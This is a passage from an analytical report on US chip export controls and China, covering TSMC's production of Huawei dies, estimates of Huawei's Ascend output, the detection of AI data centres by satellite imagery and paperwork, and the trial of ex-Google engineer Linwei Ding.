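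US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal sales. In an August letter, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers that TSMC made for Sophgo at roughly $500 million. Doubling that gives the $1 billion that Reuters' sources mentioned. Notebookcheck wrote that TSMC had been fined this amount, but there is no public record of a fine, and the committee still called the penalty "potential" in its letter.

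Any penalty for TSMC seems likely to be less than $1 billion. Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026) reports that the German company voluntarily disclosed shipments worth $72 million and paid half their value. At that rate TSMC would owe about $250 million. Seagate, a maker of hard disks, paid $300 million in 2023 for $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei.

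### Why nobody stopped it sooner

TSMC made the dies in 2023 and 2024, according to the committee's letter, so the scheme may have run for more than a year before anyone outside noticed. TSMC says in its annual report that it can see little of where its customers' chips end up and may be unable to check a chip's performance. That is partly fair, because performance also depends on the clock speed and memory the customer chooses later. Customers could also lie about the specifications and the end user, according to the committee's letter.

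But TSMC did have the design. Heim argues that it was plainly for AI, and that TSMC should not have made it for any company with headquarters in China, given the risk of diversion to Huawei. TSMC had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910 before the 2020 cutoff, so it had an older Huawei layout to compare with the new one. The Tom's Hardware article says the new dies were that same design. If so, TSMC would have caught them by comparing the layouts. But the article was wrong about the 910C, so its claim about the dies needs better support.

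The $500 million order was also small for TSMC, at around 0.3% of its combined 2023 and 2024 revenue of about $160 billion. Supermicro, by contrast, got about 5% of its revenue from the front company in the smuggling case.

American agencies didn't need to spy on TSMC, because the Commerce Department could ask it for documents. But they needed a reason to ask about Sophgo, which was not yet on any restricted list. Chinese hackers have targeted Taiwanese chip firms, but this scheme needed only a plausible customer. An intercepted message or a source inside Huawei might have exposed it, though there is no public evidence that any agency had either. The scheme was exposed because Huawei sold the finished processors, so a laboratory could get one and take it apart. That would have been much harder if Huawei had kept them all in its own data centers.

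In January 2025 BIS issued a rule on due diligence by foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Under the rule, foundries had to presume that any chip made on a 16-nanometer or finer process was a restricted AI chip unless an exception applied. The House Select Committee on the CCP objected that a Chinese designer could still qualify for an exception by keeping a chip under 30 billion transistors and leaving out high-bandwidth memory. In June 2026 a former State Department official warned that front companies could still order custom chips, according to Nellis's *US lawmakers urge tighter rules on contract chipmakers*.

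The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring foundries to get a license to transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the designer is not "approved" or "authorized" (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). TSMC has reportedly held back some shipments while it checks its customers (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*). Patel and colleagues believed in 2025 that Huawei was still getting network switches and data center processors from TSMC through shell companies. If they are right, these checks might expose those purchases.

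### Counting chips made inside China

The Commerce Department can't demand records from SMIC, China's leading foundry, as it can from TSMC. American officials who want to see where a chipmaking machine ended up need China's permission, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them, according to the House committee. Outsiders therefore estimate Huawei's production from its inputs, because it can make only as many processors as its scarcest part allows.

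Analysts first estimate how many wafers Chinese factories can process, using the sales to China that foreign equipment makers report. Those sales came to $38 billion in 2024. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometer and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. Huawei gets only part of this capacity, because the same lines also make phone chips.

The next step is to turn wafers into working dies:

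good dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield falls exponentially as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910C's size, 665 square millimeters. SMIC does not publish its yields, but if 40% of the dies work, each wafer gives 32 good dies, enough for 16 processors. The Ascend 950, Huawei's 2026 model, uses two dies of about 400 square millimeters. At the same defect density, about 58% of those would work, and a wafer would give around 41 processors. A modest error in the assumed yield can therefore change the estimate a great deal.

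Memory also limits how many processors Huawei can build, and the supply is easier to count because much of it came from South Korea. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, seven million of them from Samsung in the month between the announcement of US controls and the compliance deadline. A 910C needs eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

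But this limit depends on the design, which Huawei can change. A 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei concluded that one version of the Ascend 950 uses slower but more plentiful memory. Part of its evidence is a photograph said to show the processor, with the memory too far from the compute dies to be the high-bandwidth kind. Epoch AI adds up the processors that each source of memory could support and gets 1.5 million for 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents. It notes that this matches a press report of Huawei's expectations. The match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because half of the 1.5 million comes from another press report about Huawei's plans.

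In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. By Epoch AI's specifications, a B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, so the range is roughly 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch AI's estimate.

The main official figure dates from June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei's production capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports. He did not explain how his staff calculated it. The House committee was still repeating the number in April 2026. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports figures for the 910C only, which people familiar with Huawei's plans gave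 to Bloomberg.

| What the figure covers | Number | Source | How they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Ascend capacity | 200,000 or fewer | Commerce Department | Not disclosed |
| 2025, 910C only | about 300,000 | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2025, all Ascend | 805,000 | Patel and colleagues | Factory capacity, yields and memory |
| 2025, all Ascend | 800,000 | Epoch AI | Analysts' estimate |
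| 2026, 910C only | about 600,000 | IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | People familiar with Huawei's plans |
| 2026, all Ascend | 1.5 million | Epoch AI | Memory supply and press reports |

Part of the gap for 2025 may exist because Kessler was counting only what Chinese factories could make, leaving out the dies Huawei had stockpiled from TSMC. But Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC alone could make enough dies for more than a million processors that year, so the stockpile would not explain the whole gap unless they had overestimated SMIC's yields. The Commerce Department may have had secret information that yields were lower, or it may have been wrong. Outsiders can't tell which, because the department hasn't published its method.

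## Finding data centers by satellite and by paperwork

AI chips are useful only once they are installed in a building with enough power and cooling. If outsiders could find every such building and identify the chips inside, they could check the shaky estimates of how many chips Huawei makes and how many are smuggled into China. Large buildings are fairly easy to find. What they contain is often public in the United States, but outsiders mostly have to guess in China.

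### What gives a data center away

Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, and at most modern AI data centers the cooling equipment is too bulky to fit indoors. Epoch AI, which produced the smuggling estimates, also runs a public database of these sites. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans on top, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. American substations usually stand in the open, while Chinese ones are often inside plain rectangular buildings, though the cables coming out are still visible.

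The researchers usually start from a company announcement, a news story or a social media post and then look for the site. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned the county for newly cleared land, found some large buildings and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are coarse, but they are taken often enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were finished. Counting cooling fans requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

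Documents fill many of the gaps. American developers usually need an air permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Grid operators announce large new customers. Construction firms describe their projects in publicity material, and job advertisements for technicians tend to name the town.

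To get from a picture to a number, the researchers count the cooling units, estimate each unit's capacity from the size and number of its fans, and calculate the power that the computers use, known as IT power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One Google building in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The formula's first two terms give a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, or about 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

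Most estimates are looser than that. Epoch AI thinks its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It tuned its model on some of the cases it uses to check the model, so the errors may be larger at new sites. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. When the researchers mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious fans outside.

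The last step is to divide the power by what each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. That figure depends on the type of chip. If no company has named the type, Epoch AI looks at which chips the presumed owner was buying about three months earlier.

### How small a site can be and still stand out

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked at what size a data center becomes too small to find. They were testing whether an international agreement to limit AI could be enforced. They concluded that facilities above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them.

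Cooling is again the reason. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building looks odd. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning.

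The main test result comes from an image classifier that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite pictures. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts, though four sites is a very small sample. None of the sites tested were between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the smallest size it can detect could lie anywhere in that range.

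Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the classifier's false alarm rate. If it wrongly flagged 1% of a million industrial buildings, analysts would have 10,000 buildings to check.

The computing power that a megawatt supports also depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's figures for two sites described below, 10 megawatts of IT power supports about 12,000 H100-equivalents with recent Nvidia chips but only about 5,600 with Huawei's. A Chinese site that relies on Huawei chips is therefore easier to spot than an American site with the same computing power. As Nvidia's chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing will continue to get harder to see. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies to sites as small as about one megawatt, so satellites won't help enforce it at the smallest sites.

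Electricity records have a similar limit. A 10-megawatt load that never drops at night is unusual, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too. A government also needs the utility's cooperation, or a spy there, to see the records. An operator can also generate its own power. Intercepting network traffic doesn't help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building.

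Koopmanschap and Barten also used Epoch AI's records of who owns the world's AI chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner, a group that could easily include the smuggled ones.

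Far fewer chips had a known location. The study says Epoch AI had identified the facilities that house 15% of them. That figure is out of date, since it comes from the database's launch in November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites. By 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%, and its *Data Centers* lists 99 sites. Coverage tripled in about a year mostly because the researchers looked at more places. Much of the rest is probably in China and in sites below 100 megawatts that nobody has examined yet.

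The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. Government satellites take sharper pictures. In 2019 Donald Trump posted a photograph of an Iranian launch site, and outside analysts judged that it showed details as small as about 10 centimeters. The study also acknowledges that it leaves out legal and political obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

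### Hiding on purpose

All of this assumes that the operator isn't hiding the data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they consider one at the upper end hard to hide. They use chip records to set a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster. Many of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner could probably be traced with more work, which would leave on the order of a million.

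*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines one way to hide a data center, which is to put the computers in sealed steel pods on the seabed. Microsoft ran a pod off Orkney for two years, and the Chinese company Highlander operates commercial ones off Hainan. But Highlander's newer facility near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026, while a cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 150 megawatts.

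Such a cluster might consist of 75 to 100 pods spread over two to nine hectares. It would be hard to detect once it was running. Sea-surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, so the operator only has to keep the warming below that. In the study's extreme case, 200 megawatts of heat enters a strip of water 100 meters wide and 10 meters deep. A current of 0.17 meters a second would limit the warming to 0.3 degrees, and coastal currents are usually faster. The transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, the same pitch as ships and wind farms, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers, which probably means inside the other country's territorial waters.

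Building and maintaining a seabed cluster would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables this would need, and they normally broadcast their positions. Large training runs also need constant repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours, when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour, and technicians can't reach a pod on the seabed to replug a cable. The operator would have to install a lot of spare equipment, at great cost, or keep sending ships.

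Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would more likely choose an old mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. That seems right, so their reassuring result about the sea has little bearing on the more likely methods. A data center disguised as a factory would still have to get rid of its heat, but a factory could plausibly have cooling towers.

### What each country publishes

A Chinese analyst can learn a great deal about American data centers from permits, utility filings, securities filings and local news, all of which are online. Epoch AI publishes its estimates for free, and SemiAnalysis sells companies its own model, which also draws on satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes. Cleanview, a company that tracks projects from permits and filings, lists 815 data centers in Texas,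 while the Texas Tribune reports about 300 in operation and 200 in development. Part of the difference is probably that Cleanview counts individual buildings.

Even so, American records leave gaps. Epoch AI's *Vantage TX1* describes a site in San Antonio with an estimated 39,000 H100-equivalents. The site's air permits list a third building that is not yet under construction, but Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips. Developers often file under the name of a subsidiary created for one project, so an analyst must search company registers to find the parent company. Private contracts between cloud companies and AI labs also hide who uses which part of a site.

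Less paperwork is available on Chinese data centers, but there is still a good deal of it. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) counted more than 250 AI data centers that China had built or announced by mid-2024. Strider is an American business intelligence firm and SCSP is a Washington think tank focused on competition with China. Including announced projects can inflate the total, because local officials like to advertise investment and some projects never go ahead. In Inner Mongolia, projects already in operation account for only 7.46% of planned investment in computing, according to Trivium China (2026), a consultancy. Epoch AI leaves out projects where construction hasn't started. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which maps Epoch AI's data, found three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of open sources.

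The best-known discovery from Chinese documents came in July 2025, when Bloomberg News went through investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found 39 planned data centers in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai. The developers planned to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, mostly H100s and H200s, which they could not legally buy. Most of the chips were meant for a single compound in Xinjiang.

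The documents showed what the developers wanted, but Bloomberg could not establish that they had the chips or how they would get them. People familiar with American investigations told Bloomberg that all of China had about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, a tiny fraction of later estimates of smuggling. Satellite images could show whether anyone had built and cooled a compound of that size, but not that the chips inside were Nvidia's.

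China also publishes totals, which allow a rough check on the satellite estimates. Trivium China reported in May 2026 that Inner Mongolia had 277 exaflops of AI computing power, about 17% of the national total. If this counts 16-bit operations, as Chinese figures usually do, it equals about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for two campuses there, based mostly on images of cooling equipment, added up to 164,000 at the time, which is consistent with the regional total. On the same 16-bit assumption, the national total would be about 1.6 million, somewhat below the roughly two million implied by Epoch AI's smuggling study for the end of 2025. Local officials may not count smuggled chips, or Epoch AI's figure may be too high.

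Some Chinese sources have closed. Chinese supercomputing centers largely stopped submitting their fastest machines to the TOP500, the international ranking, after Washington began restricting the centers. In 2023 the financial database Wind cut some foreign customers off from Chinese company records. Some Chinese websites don't open from abroad. Google's maps blur or misplace the surroundings of some data centers, while maps from the Chinese company Baidu are more accurate but can offer little information about the sites. There seems to be no public count of the data center tenders that officials have taken down. A foreign analyst can copy a tender before it is removed, but China's counterespionage law makes it riskier for someone in China to help.

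### A site in Texas and a site in Inner Mongolia

Two sites with similar computing capacity show the difference in openness. One is the first building of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, and the other is a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, run by the Chinese data center company VNET. Each has a little over 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*.

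| | Abilene, Building 1 | VNET campus, Ulanqab |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 127,000 H100-equivalents | 123,000 H100-equivalents |
| IT power | 103 MW | 221 MW |
| Land clearing began | May 2024 | March 2024 |
| Reached this size | September 2025 | December 2025 |
| Chips | Nvidia GB200, from company statements | Huawei Ascend 910C, estimated |
| Chip owner | Oracle | ByteDance, marked "speculative" |
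| User | OpenAI | ByteDance, marked "speculative" |

Scaled to 100,000 H100-equivalents, with 40% added for cooling and other overhead, the Texas site would draw about 115 megawatts and the Chinese one about 250. Both are more than ten times the size below which detection becomes difficult. At each site, an outsider could see the land being cleared well over a year before it reached 100,000 H100-equivalents.

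In Texas, the air permit application for the first two buildings includes blueprints, and filings with a state licensing agency give expected completion dates for the halls. The developer, Crusoe, published the power capacity and the number of chips in a report, and OpenAI said that Oracle had begun delivering Nvidia racks in June 2025. In a satellite image from late September, cars were parked in rows outside the first building while construction trucks still surrounded the second. Crusoe announced on 30 September that the first phase was live. Epoch AI had six separate sources for the power of each building, with figures ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts including cooling, and used 147 as its estimate.

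Even with this much evidence, Epoch AI misjudged when the next two buildings would start running. They looked finished in pictures from March 2026, so it estimated that they were running from 1 April. On 22 April, Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were in operation, which covered only the first two buildings. Epoch AI then moved the date to late May, according to its *Changelog*. It also removed six buildings from its estimate for a Meta campus in Ohio after an industry expert explained that they were not AI buildings, which cut the planned total from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1 million.

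Corrections like these are rarer for Ulanqab. VNET held a signing ceremony with the city government and has said that the campus handles requests related to training large language models. It reports to American investors because its shares trade on Nasdaq, but it hasn't named its customer or the chips. Outsiders might not know if a building took six months to begin operating after its structure was complete, rather than the three months Epoch AI assumed.

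Images can give better clues about whether a Chinese site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers another Inner Mongolian campus, with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the towers, parked cars, and colored smears on the cooling fans. The smears appear when the blades are spinning, because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments. A local government notice from September 2026 confirmed that one more building had passed its completion checks.

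The power estimate for the same campus seems solid. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI used the cooling equipment on four buildings to estimate their power at 286 megawatts, then compared this with a 304-megawatt substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators. The number of chips is much less certain, because Epoch AI worked out which Huawei chips were there partly from its own estimates of Huawei's sales. The result therefore can't provide the independent check on Huawei's chip production that an American official would most like to have.

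The estimate depends heavily on the type of chip. If VNET's customer had filled the same 221 megawatts with the Nvidia chips used in Abilene, the campus would have about 270,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice Epoch AI's figure, and its roof would look the same in satellite images. One hint that this did not happen is that Ulanqab as a whole has 172,000 petaflops in operation, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. In 16-bit operations that is about 174,000 H100-equivalents, enough for the campus with Huawei chips but too little for one full of Nvidia's. This evidence depends on the city reporting honestly, and a company with smuggled chips has little reason to declare them.

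It is just as hard to see what the chips are computing, even in Texas, where OpenAI has not said which jobs run in which hall. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs rules that make computing providers identify their customers, because it can't otherwise know how China uses computing power. Such rules would bind only providers subject to American law, so they would not cover data centers in Ulanqab.

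The American claim of February 2026 that DeepSeek trained a model on banned Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, is difficult to check. The official who made it declined to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek got the chips, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. Five thousand Blackwells would need roughly 10 megawatts, so they could take up a small part of a much larger building full of Huawei chips. Satellites could confirm that the building exists but not which chips are inside, so the information probably came from a person, an intercepted message or a hacked network.

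Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarizes the earlier report by The Information, which described a possible route for the chips. According to that report, companies installed the chips in data centers in countries where they were legal, waited for inspectors to approve them, then took the servers apart and shipped them to China. If so, the chips would have been in the right place when inspectors checked.

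Washington has been slow to act on what it says it knows. It reportedly prepared to add DeepSeek to its Entity List for supporting China's military and intelligence services, but held off to avoid raising tensions (Morales, 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*). The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek is planning a site of about one gigawatt in Ulanqab that would run on Huawei chips and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to people familiar with the project. Satellites will easily track its construction, but analysts may have to examine AI models for evidence of which chips were used. In November 2026, researchers reported finding traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

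## The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Making thousands of AI chips work as one machine requires designs and software that overhead imagery cannot show. Google has been refining its own for more than a decade. Between May 2022 and spring 2023, one of its software engineers, Linwei Ding, copied more than a thousand confidential documents to a personal account. Google did not find out until the end of 2023. A jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions, the only ones that tied the theft to the Chinese government.

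### From the first upload to the arrest

Ding, a Chinese citizen who also goes by Leon, moved to the United States for a master's degree in 2010 and joined Google in 2019. He worked on software that helps GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells, handle AI jobs efficiently, which gave him access to much of what he later took. According to The Wire China's detailed account of the trial, he was looking for work in China and began exchanging messages with a recruiter there in August 2020. By early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six companies without success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience in GPU research.

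In April 2022 the recruiter put Ding in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a startup working on data security and encryption. The two men spoke in May. Ding made his first upload on 21 May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his own Google account. A member of Google's security team testified that pasting removed details the monitoring software checks for, such as author names and folder locations. The software records about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, Ding's files made up roughly one in every 1.7 million uploads and downloads over the year he was copying.

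In June 2022 Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, and he accepted. In August Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal website and suggested he tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was not confidential after they left the job. He spent five months in China from late October 2022, helping Rongshu look for investors while still employed by Google. After ChatGPT came out, he and Yuan planned a system for training large language models on thousands of Nvidia chips, but the venture capital firms they approached did not invest. Ding left Rongshu in late April 2023, and his uploads stopped at about the same time.

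By the end of May he was presenting himself as the head of his own company, Zhisuan, and applying to MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup incubator. Prosecutors said he listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, supplied an email address he had set up himself, and downloaded a voice-changing program the day before the incubator was due to call. MiraclePlus accepted him. In November he told investors in Beijing that he would replicate and upgrade Google's platform, and the incubator published a summary the next day.

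On 2 December Ding, still in China, uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. Some contained information about employees, so the company suspected that he wanted to poach colleagues. An investigator called him by video on 8 December, when it was 1 a.m. in China. Ding denied that he was looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case.

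An intern scanned Ding's badge at his California office that same day, as she had on 4 and 6 December. According to the indictment, Google's system sends security staff an "Impossible Location Signal" when an employee's badge and computer appear in different places. The Wire China reports that the company failed to flag the mismatch. The indictment also says that Google automatically limits network access for employees traveling in China, yet Ding still uploaded files from there.

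Google learned of the presentation around 29 December, three days after Ding resigned, because somebody outside the company, who has not been publicly identified, passed on word of it. Investigators searched his older activity only after that, and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but that is true only of the last 66 files.

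Google suspended Ding's network access that night but did not lock his laptop until the next morning. In the meantime he deleted thousands of PDFs, but the copies in his personal account survived. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket, and arrested him in March. Google had discovered the uploads more than 19 months after the first one.

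### What he took, and how much

The files described Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs for itself, and the machines that hold them. They also covered Google's GPU systems, a network card called the SmartNIC that moves data between machines, and the software that spreads one job across thousands of chips. The charges concerned information about building and running these systems, not the weights of any AI model. This information could be particularly useful in China, because a developer with weaker chips has to link more of them to do the same work.

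Published figures for the size of the theft range from 500 files to 14,000 pages, but they count different things and are consistent with each other.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 66 files | Uploads that Google noticed in December 2023 |
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the first indictment, March 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Confidential files in the second indictment, February 2025 |
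| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything uploaded from May 2022 to spring 2023, as presented in court |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors called trade secrets |

Investigators raised their count of files from 500 to 1,255 as they worked through the account, and some news reports were still using the first figure when the judge sentenced Ding. The "more than two thousand pages" in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* refers only to the trade secrets, which make up about a sixth of the pages.

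Prosecutors said the documents would let a competitor skip much of the design work on an AI supercomputer. Steve Novak, an expert for the defense, found it very implausible that anyone could rebuild even part of the system from those 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports the defense's claim that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents and that some of the information was already public in patents. The jury decided that the documents were trade secrets, and the judge upheld that part of the verdict.

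### Two crimes with different requirements

Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the US criminal code, requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner economically. Economic espionage, under section 1831, requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent, or a body that such a government controls. The maximum sentence per count is 10 years for theft of trade secrets and 15 years for economic espionage. Both charges can cover the same act of copying.

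Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the economic espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had not disclosed any secrets. Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He held that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit to a foreign government can be reputational, strategic or tactical.

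But Chhabria also narrowed what prosecutors could rely on. He accepted that an internal Zhisuan memo about selling services to public universities and city governments was enough to take the charge to trial, but he was more doubtful of the theory that Ding meant to help China by advancing its national AI goals. Prosecutors would have to show a benefit to the government, "not solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests". At a hearing in April 2025, he said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

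### The verdict and the judge's reversal

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. A senior FBI official said Ding had stolen the technology "on behalf of China's government".

Prosecutors drew most of their evidence for that from Ding's attempts to win business. His presentations to investors cited national policies on AI. He applied to a government talent program in Shanghai and wrote that his product would help China match the rest of the world in computing infrastructure. In early November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was ready to invest 10 million yuan alongside the incubator. His list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a research institute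 of China Mobile. The Justice Department said he meant to benefit two state-controlled entities by helping to build an AI supercomputer and working on custom chips.

Chhabria's main objection was that Ding finished uploading in spring 2023, but the evidence of his dealings with state bodies began that September. To prove espionage, prosecutors had to show that he already meant to benefit the Chinese government when he stole the files.

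Prosecutors first argued that jurors could infer Ding's earlier intent from his later conduct. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* quotes prosecutor Casey Boome telling Judge Chhabria that Ding could have conceived the plan "as far back as May 2022". The judge had already called a similar inference "too great a leap".

Prosecutors also pointed to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer while courting state-linked customers. By then he had signed the statement that he had deleted everything. But Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen was a new theft, and said prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as one. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have solved the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

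On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government or that Ding meant to give it the secrets. At most, he wrote, Ding had by late 2023 "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". According to Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026), Chhabria called it a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime.

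The judge's reading fits the evidence from 2022 better. Ding's messages from that year are about a salary, a private startup and its investors, and he had no state customers in mind. The prosecutors' reading is stronger for the autumn of 2023. If Zhisuan had built a copy of Google's system for a state-owned company, the company would have benefited, as Ding must have known. The law also covers possessing secrets that one knows to be stolen, and prosecutors cited that provision in the indictment. They might have done better to base the espionage charge on the files he still held that autumn. The acquittal therefore leaves open whether Ding meant to serve state bodies by the end of 2023.

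### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the guideline range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Federal guidelines for theft depend heavily on the financial loss, so such a low range suggests that the court found little measurable loss. The judge may have stopped a day short of a year because of Ding's green card, since immigration law treats a theft sentence of a year or more much more severely.

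Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Reports differ on the size of his fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives $25,000.

Chhabria's descriptions of the crime are hard to reconcile. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Twelve days earlier, his acquittal order had used the phrase "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Atkins (2026), in *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, takes to describe the theft. It would fit Ding's efforts to sell to the Chinese state much better than a year of steady copying. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests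 the limits of economic espionage*, likewise think a defendant's ineptitude can weaken the proof of intent.

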